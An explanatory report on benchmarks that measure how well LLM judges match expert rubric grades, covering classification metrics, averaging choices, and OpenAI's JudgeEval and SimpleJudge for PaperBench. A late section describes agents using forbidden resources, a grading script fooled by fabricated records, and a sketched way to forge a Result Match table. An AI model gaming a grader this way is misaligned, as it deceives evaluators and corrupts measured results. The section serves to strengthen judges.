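# Benchmarks that test LLM judges against human grades: metrics, averaging across tasks, and cost

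## What a judge benchmark measures

A judge benchmark is a set of work that human experts have already graded. Researchers use it to measure how accurately a language model grades the same work. The model receives a piece of work and a marking scheme, and decides whether the work meets each line of the scheme. The researchers then compare its decisions with the experts'. Some papers call such a set a meta-benchmark or a meta-evaluation, because it evaluates a model that is itself being used to evaluate work.

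### Why rubrics, and why a model applies them

A program can grade a multiple-choice exam by comparing letters and a small coding exercise by running it. These methods don't work on a research report or a reply to a worried patient, because many different answers would be acceptable. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) notes that these counts correlate only weakly with expert judgment on long open-ended work. A language model can also give a single overall grade, but that grade combines largely unrelated qualities, and the answer's length can affect it.

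The usual solution is a rubric, a list of specific requirements that a grader checks one at a time. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, uses rubrics developed with the papers' own authors. The rubrics divide the replication of 20 papers into 8,316 requirements, each small enough that the researchers estimated an expert who knew the paper could check it in under fifteen minutes. A replication's score is a weighted average of the pass/fail grades.

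In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that mix several kinds of thinking, each requirement must be clear, test exactly one thing, be measurable, and not depend on the others. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, discarded about 6% of the requirements they collected from earlier benchmarks because they were ambiguous or impossible to verify. For instance, a request for the "most up-to-date" information has no right answer unless it specifies a date or source.

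Some direct evidence suggests that rubrics help model judges agree with human graders. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) had physicians grade model answers to 50 medical cases. Scores from a model working through a rubric correlated with the physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for a model giving one overall mark. With only 50 cases, the size of that gap is uncertain. Rubrics also don't remove the influence of answer length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) prompted two models for concise, default and detailed answers, and found that rubric scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by about 0.058 per thousand extra characters. Part of that rise may be deserved, since a longer answer can meet more of the rubric's criteria.

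Human experts should apply the rubrics themselves when there is only one attempt to grade, but a benchmark has to grade every new model on every task, often several times, which would take experts too long. Starace and colleagues found that grading one replication took an expert tens of hours. Peng and colleagues needed about 500 person-hours to label 2,458 requirements, or roughly twelve minutes each. So a language model does the routine grading, and experts grade one fixed sample to check the model's grades against.

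### The terms

Papers use different names for the parts of a judge benchmark, so this report uses one set of terms. An *attempt* is the work being graded, such as a code repository, a report or a chatbot's reply. A *criterion* is one line of the rubric, which an attempt either meets or fails. PaperBench calls it a leaf node because its rubrics are trees, and Peng and colleagues, confusingly, call each line a rubric. The *gold label* is the human grade on one criterion of one attempt, which the benchmark treats as correct. The *pass rate*, called prevalence in statistics, is the share of gold labels that are "met".

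A *judge* is a language model together with its prompt and the code around it, and the model inside is the *backend*. The distinction matters because the prompt and code can also change the verdicts. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with language models, sends each criterion to the model in a separate call to keep a good impression on one criterion from affecting the verdict on the next (a halo effect). The judge in *BLUEX v2* (2026), which grades answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, must give a true-or-false verdict and cite the passage that supports it. Researchers can swap the backend in either setup and keep everything else the same, which is how they compare models as graders.

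### Why the grader needs a test of its own

A judge can make mistakes that look sensible. In an example that Peng and colleagues condensed from a real case, a coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but mentioned the rule in its refusal. The judge had to decide whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. It marked this criterion as met because the assistant had refused to reveal secrets. The gold label was "not met" because the assistant, though right to refuse, had exposed the instruction.

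*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that errors on single criteria can carry through into the total score and then into any use of that score, including training the next model. Grading can also involve a conflict of interest. In *BLUEX v2*, the same model, Sabiá-4, wrote the criteria, graded the answers and was one of the 21 models evaluated, which the paper lists as a threat to validity.

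How often judges go wrong depends heavily on the backend model and the material being judged. Peng and colleagues tested 18 models on research reports and coding-agent logs, using balanced accuracy (defined below), on which random guessing scores 50. The best backend scored 94.7 on the reports and another scored 89.4 on the coding logs, close to the human reference scores of 94.5 and 90.5. Llama-3.1-8B, a small older model, scored 51.6 on the reports, close to chance.

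Pan and colleagues report much lower figures on a deliberately hard set of instruction-following criteria, where GPT-4o, a popular judge, scored 56.0. They built the set from cases on which four models disagreed. The result needs some care because the labels come from the agreement of two further models rather than from people, and one of those two, o3, had the highest score on the hard set, 84.8. When people checked 160 criteria from the benchmark, they agreed with the labels 85% of the time.

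### Grading an answer or choosing between two

Much of the earlier work on judges tested instead whether a model can pick the better of two answers. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) still takes this approach. Its five judge models see a pair of answers and return only the letter A or B. The study repeats each comparison with the answers swapped and with reworded instructions to see whether the verdict holds.

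Choosing the better of two reports is a different skill from grading one against criteria. A judge may correctly prefer one report to another while being wrong about whether either cites its sources, and a rubric score is built entirely from verdicts of the second kind. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, observes that pairwise comparison naturally produces balanced labels, so the plain share of correct answers is a suitable measure. Labels for criteria can be unbalanced. If the attempts are poor, nearly all the gold labels will be "not met", and this imbalance causes most of the difficulties with the metrics below. The judge benchmarks in the rest of this report all concern grading by criterion.

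### Four kinds of verdict

For each criterion there are two possible verdicts and two possible gold labels, hence four combinations. Take an invented set of 100 criteria, of which the experts marked 20 as met, and suppose a judge graded them like this:

| | Gold label: met | Gold label: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: met | 15 true positives (TP) | 10 false positives (FP) | 25 |
| Judge: not met | 5 false negatives (FN) | 70 true negatives (TN) | 75 |
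| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

"Positive" here means "met", and "true" means that the judge and the gold label agree. This table, called a confusion matrix, contains everything needed to compute the usual metrics.

The judge made 15 errors, but its verdicts give a pass rate of 25%, only five points above the true 20%, because five of its wrongful passes cancel out five wrongful fails. A total score can therefore be close to the true score even when many individual grades are wrong, which is a good reason to compare grades one criterion at a time.

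### The metrics

*Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are correct:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) = 85/100 = 0.85

Accuracy ignores where the errors fall. A judge that marked all 100 criteria "not met" without reading anything would still score 0.80. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient*, warn that accuracy and F1 (below) can both be inflated on unbalanced data like this.

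*Precision* is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that are right:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 15/25 = 0.60

It leaves out everything the judge marked "not met", so a judge can keep its precision high by passing only the most obvious cases.

*Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of truly met criteria that the judge recognises:

recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 15/20 = 0.75

It leaves out the unmet criteria, and a judge that passes everything has perfect recall.

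*Specificity* is the same thing for the other class, the share of truly unmet criteria that the judge marks as unmet:

specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 70/80 = 0.875

It leaves out the met criteria, and a judge that fails everything has perfect specificity.

*F1* combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 30/45 = 0.667

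The F1 formula does not include true negatives. The judge in the example correctly failed 70 criteria, but its F1 would be the same if it had correctly failed 7 or 7,000.

*Class-averaged F1* repairs this by computing F1 twice, once for each class, and taking the mean. With "not met" in the leading role, F1 is 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN) = 140/155 = 0.903, so:

class-averaged F1 = (0.667 + 0.903) / 2 = 0.785

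FP and FN enter both halves only as a sum, so the measure doesn't depend on the direction of the errors. Ten wrongful passes and five wrongful fails count the same as five wrongful passes and ten wrongful fails.

*Balanced accuracy* is the mean of recall and specificity:

balanced accuracy = (0.75 + 0.875) / 2 = 0.813

Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, interprets balanced accuracy as the chance that the verdict is correct if you pick one of the two classes at random and then pick a random item from that class. Balanced accuracy doesn't account for the pass rate, so it doesn't show how far to trust a particular "met" verdict when met criteria are rare.

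*Cohen's kappa* asks how far agreement exceeds what two graders would reach by chance, given how often each of them says "met". In the example the experts say it 20% of the time and the judge 25%, so chance agreement is 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.65, and:

kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.571

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It treats the two graders alike, even though the benchmark takes the human grades as correct. Collot and colleagues object to it partly for this reason.

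### Swapping the positive class

Calling "met" the positive class was a choice. Someone who cares mainly about catching failures might call "not met" positive instead. No verdict changes, but TP trades places with TN, and FP with FN:

| Metric | "Met" is positive | "Not met" is positive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.933 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Specificity | 0.875 | 0.75 |
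| F1 | 0.667 | 0.903 |
| Class-averaged F1 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.813 | 0.813 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.571 | 0.571 |

Switching which class counts as positive swaps recall and specificity, but it changes the values of precision and F1, and F1 can move from mediocre to excellent. *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* makes the same point about a classifier biased towards a large majority class, whose F1 is high if that class is labelled positive and low if it is labelled negative. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which class was treated as positive. Some rubrics also contain negative criteria, for which "met" is the bad outcome. Yan and colleagues, for example, include a criterion for whether an answer wrongly suggests antibiotics for a viral infection.

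The pass rate also affects some of the metrics. Suppose the same judge, with the same recall and specificity, graded a set with 640 unmet criteria instead of 80. It would produce 80 false positives along with the same 15 true positives. Balanced accuracy would stay at 0.813. Precision would drop from 0.60 to 0.16, class-averaged F1 from 0.785 to 0.595, and kappa from 0.571 to 0.22, while accuracy would rise slightly, to 0.87. Whether a good metric should stay the same under such a change is disputed.

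All this makes it hard to say what counts as a good score in general. Zhao and colleagues compared one judge with the majority vote of three physicians on 1,296 criteria. For the same verdicts, they report an accuracy of 0.945, a class-averaged F1 of 0.930 and a kappa of 0.861. It is more useful to compare a judge's score with *expert–expert agreement*, meaning how well one expert's grades match another's. When the researchers scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements, the average class-averaged F1 was 0.904. The judge was about as close to the consensus as a physician is, at least on answers from the one model that the check covered. In Yan and colleagues' test, there was a clear gap between the corresponding figures, 0.76 for the judge and 0.89 between physicians.

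### Two meanings of "macro"

Most papers would call the class-averaged F1 above "macro-F1", but "macro" is also commonly used for averages across tasks. When Starace and colleagues tested judges on JudgeEval, their set of human-graded replications, they reported "macro-averaged" metrics, meaning metrics averaged across papers. Similarly, the "macro average" in *BLUEX v2* is a mean over 880 exam subquestions. Averaging over classes gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", while averaging over tasks gives equal weight to each task, however many criteria it has. Weighting tasks equally can matter a good deal, since the rubrics in PaperBench range from 69 criteria to 1,963. The two averages can also be combined by computing a class-averaged F1 for each task and then taking the mean over tasks.

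Even when "macro-F1" means an average over classes, the term is ambiguous. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas under that name. One is the mean of the per-class F1 scores, as above. The other averages precision and recall over the classes first, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. On the invented table they give 0.785 and 0.789, but the difference can approach 0.5. With 100 correct verdicts in each class and 10,000 errors all in the same direction, the mean of F1 scores is 0.02 and the other formula gives 0.505. Opitz and Burst recommend the mean of F1 scores and ask researchers to at least say which formula they used. Few researchers do. Opitz later reviewed 42 overview papers from a series of shared language-processing competitions, and under a quarter of them gave a formula for their metric.

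"Micro" is also ambiguous. Opitz uses micro-F1 as another name for accuracy, which is 0.85 on the invented table. Collot and colleagues use it for the ordinary F1 of the positive class, which is 0.667 on the same table.

From here on, *class-averaged* refers only to the mean over "met" and "not met", and class-averaged F1 is the mean of the two classes' F1 scores. A *task-averaged* score is the mean of a metric computed separately for each task, with every task weighted equally. A *pooled* score is a metric computed once over all the criteria from all the tasks, so tasks with long rubrics count for more.

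## Building JudgeEval from partial replications of research papers

OpenAI released JudgeEval in April 2025 to check the model that grades PaperBench attempts. JudgeEval uses the same kind of rubrics and replication attempts as PaperBench.

### PaperBench's task and rubric

An agent, here a language model that can run code and browse the web, receives a machine-learning paper and some clarifications from the paper's authors. It must write a code repository that reproduces the paper's experiments. It may not look at the authors' code, and it doesn't see the rubric. The repository must include a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs all the experiments. Once the agent stops, Starace and colleagues copy the repository to a clean machine and run the script. The run produces a log, `reproduce.log`, and any results files the code writes. Grading comes after this run so that a grader can tell results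 the code produced from numbers the agent typed in.

The rubric for each paper is a tree. The top node represents the whole replication, the nodes below it represent the paper's main contributions, and these divide further until each criterion is small enough to grade as pass or fail. Every node has a weight that reflects its importance relative to its siblings. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the top node's score is the replication's score.

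For example, a rubric's top node might have two children, with weights 3 and 1. The first child has two equally weighted criteria, and the attempt meets one of them, so this child scores 0.5. The second child has one criterion, which the attempt fails, so it scores 0. The replication score is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.375.

A wrong verdict therefore changes the replication score more on some criteria than on others. In the invented rubric, a mistake on either criterion of the first child shifts the score by 0.375, and a mistake on the only criterion of the second shifts it by 0.25. In a real rubric with a thousand criteria, many individual verdicts barely change the score. The usual classification metrics count every criterion equally, whatever its weight, so a judge's JudgeEval score can't be converted directly into an error on the replication score.

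### The three types of criterion

A Code Development criterion is met if the source code appears to correctly implement what the criterion describes. An Execution criterion is met if what it describes happened when `reproduce.sh` ran. A Result Match criterion is met if the run's output agrees with a finding in the paper.

Starace and colleagues give an example of each, apparently from the rubric for a paper on forecasting which examples a language model will forget. The Code Development criterion requires code that runs a particular model on a test set and grades its predictions by exact match. The Execution criterion requires that one version of the forecasting method has been run on every setup in one of the paper's tables, with its F1 scores recorded. The Result Match criterion requires the recorded scores to show that removing one component of the method makes the forecasts worse.

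Result Match criteria could in principle do the whole job, since matching the results is what replication means. The researchers added the other two types so that an attempt that falls short can still earn partial credit. The judge receives different material for each:

| Material | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| READMEs and documentation | yes | yes | yes |
| Source code | yes | yes | no |
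| `reproduce.sh` | yes | yes | yes |
| `reproduce.log` | no | yes | yes |
| Files the run created or changed | no | no | yes |

An attempt without a `reproduce.sh` scores zero on all Execution and Result Match criteria. The researchers' figures for the 20 papers add up to 3,674 Code Development criteria, 4,076 Execution criteria and 566 Result Match criteria. The mix varies a lot from paper to paper. One paper, on training physics-informed neural networks, has 1,815 of the Execution criteria, while another has five.

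### Making the gold attempts

JudgeEval covers five papers. Four come from PaperBench's main set of 20, and one comes from its development set, which contains a couple of workshop papers. The researchers collected partial replications of these papers, some started from scratch and others from the papers' own published code. They then graded each replication by hand on every criterion in its paper's rubric and used these grades as the gold labels.

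The replication attempts have to be partial. In a perfect attempt, every criterion would be labeled "met", so a judge that passed everything without reading it would make no mistakes. Specificity would also be undefined, because its formula would divide zero by zero. Recall would be undefined for an empty repository for the same reason. Mixing a few perfect attempts with a few empty ones would make both metrics defined, but a judge would then only need to tell a finished project from an empty folder. A partial attempt has both met and unmet criteria in the same repository, so the judge has to check details such as whether a loss function is correct or an experiment ran.

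Starace and colleagues found that authors' published code is often incomplete or has bugs, so it can't be assumed to be a perfect attempt. It also lacks the `reproduce.sh` script, which has a large effect on the grade. For example, one JudgeEval attempt replicates the paper on RICE, a reinforcement-learning method, whose rubric has 361 criteria. Only 178 of them are Code Development, so even flawless code could meet no more than those without the script. Anyone who adapted authors' code for JudgeEval would have had to add a script to get any "met" labels for the other two types of criteria.

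### How SimpleJudge reaches a verdict

OpenAI tested a judge called SimpleJudge on JudgeEval with several backends. The researchers used it with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, for PaperBench's main results. SimpleJudge grades each criterion separately and starts afresh each time, so grading the RICE attempt takes 361 rounds of the procedure below.

The surrounding code first filters the files. For Code Development and Execution criteria, it keeps source code, documentation and configuration files, and drops folders that hold other things, such as installed packages. For Result Match criteria, it keeps documentation and plain-text files likely to contain tables, but only tables that changed after `reproduce.sh` started, which excludes results files the agent saved earlier.

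If the remaining files fit into the backend's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) with 10,000 tokens to spare, the judge receives all of them. Otherwise, the code first asks the backend to rank the files by relevance, giving it the paper, the criterion, and the file names and folder structure, but not the files' contents. The code then gives the judge up to ten of the top files in that order, for as long as they fit.

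The main call contains the paper, the authors' clarifications, the selected files, and the script and log where the criterion's type allows them. It also includes some of the rubric's preceding criteria as context. The prompt tells the backend to describe what a correct attempt would look like, compare the files with that description, and give a score of 0 or 1 with an explanation. A second model, GPT-4o, then extracts the score from this answer and flags whether it is valid.

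A JudgeEval score therefore measures the whole grading process. When the researchers swap the backend, the new model ranks the files as well as giving the verdict, and its context window size affects how many files it receives. A model that reads code well could still lose points by ranking files badly based on their names.

One line of the prompt makes such a bad guess more harmful. It instructs the backend to assume that it has received all the files from the attempt and to treat anything missing as a failure, but the ranking step may have left files out. If the correct implementation is in `utils.py` and the ranking omits it, the instruction makes a wrong "not met" more likely. Starace and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but it would probably happen mainly in large repositories. They acknowledge that the judge is not deterministic, so two runs on the same attempt can give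 different verdicts.

### What the researchers did not report

The PaperBench paper doesn't give the number of attempts or criteria in JudgeEval. The only attempt it names is `rice/0`. The zero might mean that some papers have several attempts, or it might just be how the researchers number them. If each paper has one attempt, then based on the rubric sizes, the RICE attempt and the three others from the main set would have between 618 and 4,161 criteria in total, not counting those of the development paper.

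That is a wide range, but the number of attempts probably matters more than the number of criteria. If a script crashes early, hundreds of Execution criteria can be unmet for the same reason, and a judge that misreads the log can get hundreds of verdicts wrong. Starace and colleagues argue that counting PaperBench's papers can be misleading because each rubric contains hundreds of requirements. This is only partly reassuring for a judge benchmark, because hundreds of verdicts that share a cause aren't hundreds of independent tests.

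The researchers don't report the pass rate either, but it can be roughly estimated from their random baseline, a "judge" that marks criteria as met or not met at random. If it works like a fair coin, the precision of its "met" verdicts should equal the pass rate, since it picks criteria regardless of whether they were actually met. Its precision averaged 0.49 over the five papers. If this figure is for "met" verdicts, about half the gold labels in a paper are "met" on average.

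The researchers might instead have averaged precision over both classes, and random guessing would then score about 0.50 at any pass rate. Its class-averaged F1 would still vary, from 0.50 at a pass rate of 50% to 0.45 at 20% and 0.37 at 5%. The reported F1 was 0.49, so the gold labels look fairly balanced either way. This estimate is rough. The baseline's accuracy was 0.48, and its distance from the expected 0.50 gives some idea of the noise.

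Starace and colleagues call the graders human experts and write that "we manually grade" each attempt, which suggests that they did the grading themselves. They don't report how many people graded, whether any two people graded the same attempt, or whether anyone graded a replication they had written. It's also unclear whether the researchers adjusted SimpleJudge's prompts on the same five papers they tested it on, which would inflate its score.

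The front page of OpenAI's *Frontier Evals*, the public repository that contains the PaperBench code, doesn't mention JudgeEval. Anyone with the gold labels could count the attempts and calculate the pass rate, but a single set of labels can't show how often graders disagree.

The most serious of these gaps is that the researchers don't report checking one grader against another. They plot the human expert as "ideal performance" and write that their judge is less accurate than an expert. That may well be right, but they don't report how accurately an expert grades these attempts. A second expert might get an F1 of 0.95 on the same labels, or only 0.85, so it isn't clear how far o3-mini's 0.83 falls short of an expert's score.

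Other benchmarks have published such checks:

- *Idea2Plan* (2025), which tests how well models plan research, has a judge benchmark of its own that is also called JudgeEval. Two annotators independently graded 30 plans, one for each of 30 papers, and a third settled their disagreements. The first two agreed on 88.4% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.768.
- For *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of professional research reports, ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled 3,695 pairs of a report and a criterion. Each pair received two labels, and the annotators saw neither each other's labels nor the verdicts of the model judges.
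- *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) had nine graduate students label whole runs by phone-operating agents, with two to four students on each run. Their average pairwise agreement happens to be 88.4% as well, and the final labels are 492 successes and 439 failures.

The agreement expected by chance can be calculated from the observed agreement and kappa. For *Idea2Plan*, these are 0.884 and 0.768, so chance agreement is (0.884 − 0.768) / (1 − 0.768) = 0.50. This means that at least one of the two annotators answered "yes" to about half the questions, so the labels must be close to balanced.

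PaperBench attempts are much longer than research plans, and grading every one a second time would have taken tens of hours per attempt. But a second expert could have regraded a random sample of 200 criteria in less than 50 hours, at under fifteen minutes per criterion, plus the time to read the papers.

### Do the gold attempts resemble what agents produce?

PaperBench uses SimpleJudge to grade agents, so JudgeEval is most informative if its attempts look like theirs. The agents' attempts were weak, and weak in a particular way. They often contained plausible code but rarely ran it successfully. These are the average replication scores by criterion type, in percent:

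| Attempts | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35.4 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| o1, with 36 hours to work | 42.4 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| Best of three human attempts, on three papers | 72.4 | 20.4 | 8.9 |

JudgeEval's gold attempts seem quite different from the agents' attempts. On Execution criteria alone, the random baseline had an F1 of 0.48. If the gold attempts had met only 5% of those criteria, random guessing would have had an F1 of about 0.37 averaged over the two classes, or 0.09 for the "met" class alone. So JudgeEval probably contains many more successful runs than the agents managed. This is to be expected of replications adapted from the authors' code, which once produced the papers' results. The replications written from scratch may be closer to agents' work, but Starace and colleagues don't say who or what wrote them,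 or how many there are.

A more balanced set is better for measuring a judge, since there would be little to compute recall from if only 5% of the labels were "met". But the results don't carry over directly to grading agents, whose attempts may meet far fewer criteria. Suppose a judge is right 83% of the time on both met and unmet criteria, and an attempt meets 5% of its criteria. The judge would correctly pass about 4% of the criteria and wrongly pass about 16%, so the attempt would appear to meet 20%, four times the true figure.

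The agents' scores show that nothing this bad happened on the Execution criteria. SimpleJudge gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 1.8% there, and that score includes any wrongful passes, so it can't have wrongly passed more than 1.8% of the criteria by weight. Most of these failures were presumably easy to spot, since a missing or broken script is clear evidence that an attempt failed. JudgeEval may therefore understate how good the judge is at failing weak attempts.

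The low scores can't show whether SimpleJudge also failed criteria that agents had met. They are also less reassuring about Code Development, where agents earned most of their credit and the judge has to decide from the source code alone. An agent's hurried code may fail in different ways from a researcher's repository with parts missing. The researchers' code might also be easier to grade, because the backend model may have been trained on it. Starace and colleagues raise this possibility for the agents being tested, and it applies equally to the judge.

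The researchers could have graded some real attempts from their 646 agent runs. *Idea2Plan* took its 30 plans from those that models wrote in its own experiments. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), which tests agents on building financial spreadsheets, used both kinds of material.

The researchers took a correct solution for each of 109 criteria and made two versions, one that clearly met the criterion and one that deliberately violated it. They ran the judge three times on each version, and it gave the right verdict 98.2% of the time. It missed the violation in 11 of the 327 verdicts on flawed versions and wrongly failed a clean version once. They also tested the judge on agents' actual attempts, because those are what it grades in use. The 98.2% is hard to interpret without that second test, since the violations were meant to be unambiguous and real mistakes are often less clear.

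### Attempts designed to fool the judge

The gold attempts all appear from their description to be honest efforts, but an agent's attempt might not be. Starace and colleagues found that 10 of their 646 runs had used forbidden resources, such as the original authors' code, and scored those runs zero. They say they cannot rule out loopholes in the grading, and they call for future work that tests judges with adversarial submissions, ones built to earn marks they don't deserve.

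*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran a small test of this kind on another benchmark's published grading script. The task was to produce a set of data records. One submission contained the correct records, and the other contained 2,345 invented records in the right format, none of which matched a real one. Both came with the same tidy log. The script gave both submissions 0.987 out of 1.

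That result is about a different grader, but a similar trick might work on PaperBench's Result Match criteria, where the judge sees the output files but not the source code. An agent could write a program that prints the paper's published numbers into a table, and have `reproduce.sh` run it. The table would be new, so it would pass the filter on file dates, and the judge would see the right numbers without seeing the program that printed them. The attempt should still fail the Code Development and Execution criteria, where the judge can read the source.

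Result Match is also the type where SimpleJudge with o3-mini agreed best with the gold labels, but honest attempts can't show whether the judge would catch a forged table. A few forged attempts, with "not met" as the gold label for each invented result, would test this.

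## Averaging JudgeEval scores across papers and criterion types

OpenAI published the first JudgeEval results on April 2, 2025. The researchers ran SimpleJudge on five OpenAI models and averaged each metric over the five papers:

| Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
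| o1-mini | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The last three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and they ran at high effort. All five are long out of date, so the figures show what backends could do in early 2025.

On average, o1 and o3-mini got about one verdict in six wrong, GPT-4o one in four, and GPT-4o-mini more than one in three. o1-mini stands out for having the highest precision in the table but a much lower recall. If those figures describe "met" verdicts, o1-mini was a strict grader that rarely passed a criterion wrongly but failed about a quarter of the criteria that the experts had passed. However, the figures may not describe "met" verdicts, for reasons explained below.

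### Code is the hardest type to grade

Starace and colleagues also report F1 separately for the three types of criterion:

| Grader | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

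Every backend did best on Result Match, and all except GPT-4o-mini did worst on Code Development. Starace and colleagues don't test why, but the material the judge receives may explain the difference. When the judge can see the run's log or results files, the verdict is easy if a number is missing or plainly different. For Code Development it sees neither, and must work out from the source what the code would do. The researchers say their rubrics cover more than code because, in practice, nobody can fully determine whether code is correct without running it.

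The criteria can also be very detailed. One, from the rubric for a reinforcement-learning paper, requires the code to sort a reward into 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. The judge has to find the right lines, possibly in a file that the ranking step left out, and follow the arithmetic. A grader may also have to decide whether code that differs slightly from the description still matches it. For example, a rescaled reward of exactly 1 would land in a thirty-third bin, so a careful programmer might add a line to prevent that.

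Human graders face the same difficulty, so some of the judge's "errors" on code may be errors in the gold labels.

Differences in pass rate don't seem to explain much of the pattern, even though F1 depends on the pass rate. A rough correction is to divide each score's gain over the random baseline by the maximum possible gain. For o3-mini, this gives (0.72 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) = 0.49 on Code Development, 0.65 on Execution and 0.89 on Result Match, which is the same order as before the correction.

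The 0.94 on Result Match is based on few criteria, though. RICE's rubric has only 13 of that type, so changing one verdict on a single RICE attempt would move that attempt's accuracy by almost eight percentage points. I would not read much into o3-mini's lead over o1 on Result Match.

Starace and colleagues consider SimpleJudge's score of 0.72 on Code Development criteria acceptable for tracking progress on code. It is the most relevant score for PaperBench Code-Dev, a lighter version of the benchmark that doesn't run the code and grades only those criteria. SimpleJudge gets these criteria wrong most often, so its overall score of 0.83 would overstate how well it grades Code-Dev.

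### Long rubrics and short ones

PaperBench's largest rubric, for the paper on physics-informed neural networks, has 1,963 criteria. Its smallest, for a paper on stochastic interpolants (a kind of generative model), has 69. Suppose two invented judges each grade one attempt at both papers:

| | Accuracy on 1,963 criteria | Accuracy on 69 criteria | Pooled | Task-averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 95% | 60% | 93.8% | 77.5% |
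| Judge B | 60% | 95% | 61.2% | 77.5% |

For judge A, the pooled score is (0.95 × 1,963 + 0.60 × 69) / 2,032 = 0.938, and the task-averaged score is (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.775. The large rubric has 97% of the criteria, so either judge's performance on the small rubric has little effect on its pooled score. In the task-averaged score, one verdict on the small rubric has the same weight as about 28 on the large one.

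The pooled score is the chance that a verdict picked at random from all those the judge gave is right. It's the right score for estimating how many mistakes someone would have to correct, about 126 for judge A and 789 for judge B. The task-averaged score is the chance that a verdict is right if you first pick a paper at random and then one of its criteria. That is closer to what a researcher wants to know before using a judge on a new paper, whose rubric could be long or short.

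Task-averaging also suits PaperBench because its headline result is a plain average of replication scores over papers. A judge that was unreliable on five short rubrics would distort a quarter of the scores in that average, even if those rubrics held only a small share of the criteria. The drawback is noise, because short rubrics count as much as long ones and a few verdicts can shift their scores.

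Pooled accuracy always lies between the accuracies on the individual papers, but pooled class-averaged F1 can fall outside the range of the per-paper scores. Suppose there are two attempts with 100 criteria each, one that meets 90 of them and one that meets 10, and a judge passes everything in the first and fails everything in the second. Pooling the criteria gives 90 true positives, 90 true negatives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives, so the class-averaged F1 is 0.90. Within the first attempt, F1 is 0.95 for "met" and 0 for "not met", which averages to 0.47. The second attempt gives the same average with the classes reversed, so the task-averaged score is also 0.47. The pooled score is higher because it gives the judge credit for telling the good attempt from the bad one, even though the judge can't tell met criteria from unmet ones within either attempt.

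### Why the published F1 can't be recomputed

A reader who wants to check the JudgeEval figures might put GPT-4o-mini's precision and recall into the F1 formula. This gives 2 × 0.64 × 0.60 / (0.64 + 0.60) = 0.62, but the published F1 is 0.59, below both precision and recall. For o1-mini the formula gives 0.80, and the published figure is 0.78. (It is 0.77 in the breakdown by type, a small discrepancy that the researchers don't explain.)

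These discrepancies may come from averaging rather than from mistakes. Starace and colleagues say that they averaged over papers, and an average of F1 scores generally differs from the F1 of an average precision and an average recall. Suppose a judge had a precision of 0.74 and a recall of 0.45 on one paper, and 0.54 and 0.75 on another. The averages are 0.64 and 0.60, as for GPT-4o-mini. The two F1 scores are 0.56 and 0.63, and their average is 0.59. The average F1 can't exceed the F1 of the averages, because the harmonic mean lowers the score for each paper on which precision and recall are far apart.

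Averaging over the two classes has the same effect, even with a single paper. Suppose a paper has 1,000 criteria, 560 of them met, and a lenient judge correctly passes 476 of the met ones and correctly fails 154 of the 440 unmet ones:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Met" | 0.625 | 0.850 | 0.720 |
| "Not met" | 0.647 | 0.350 | 0.454 |
| Average over classes | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

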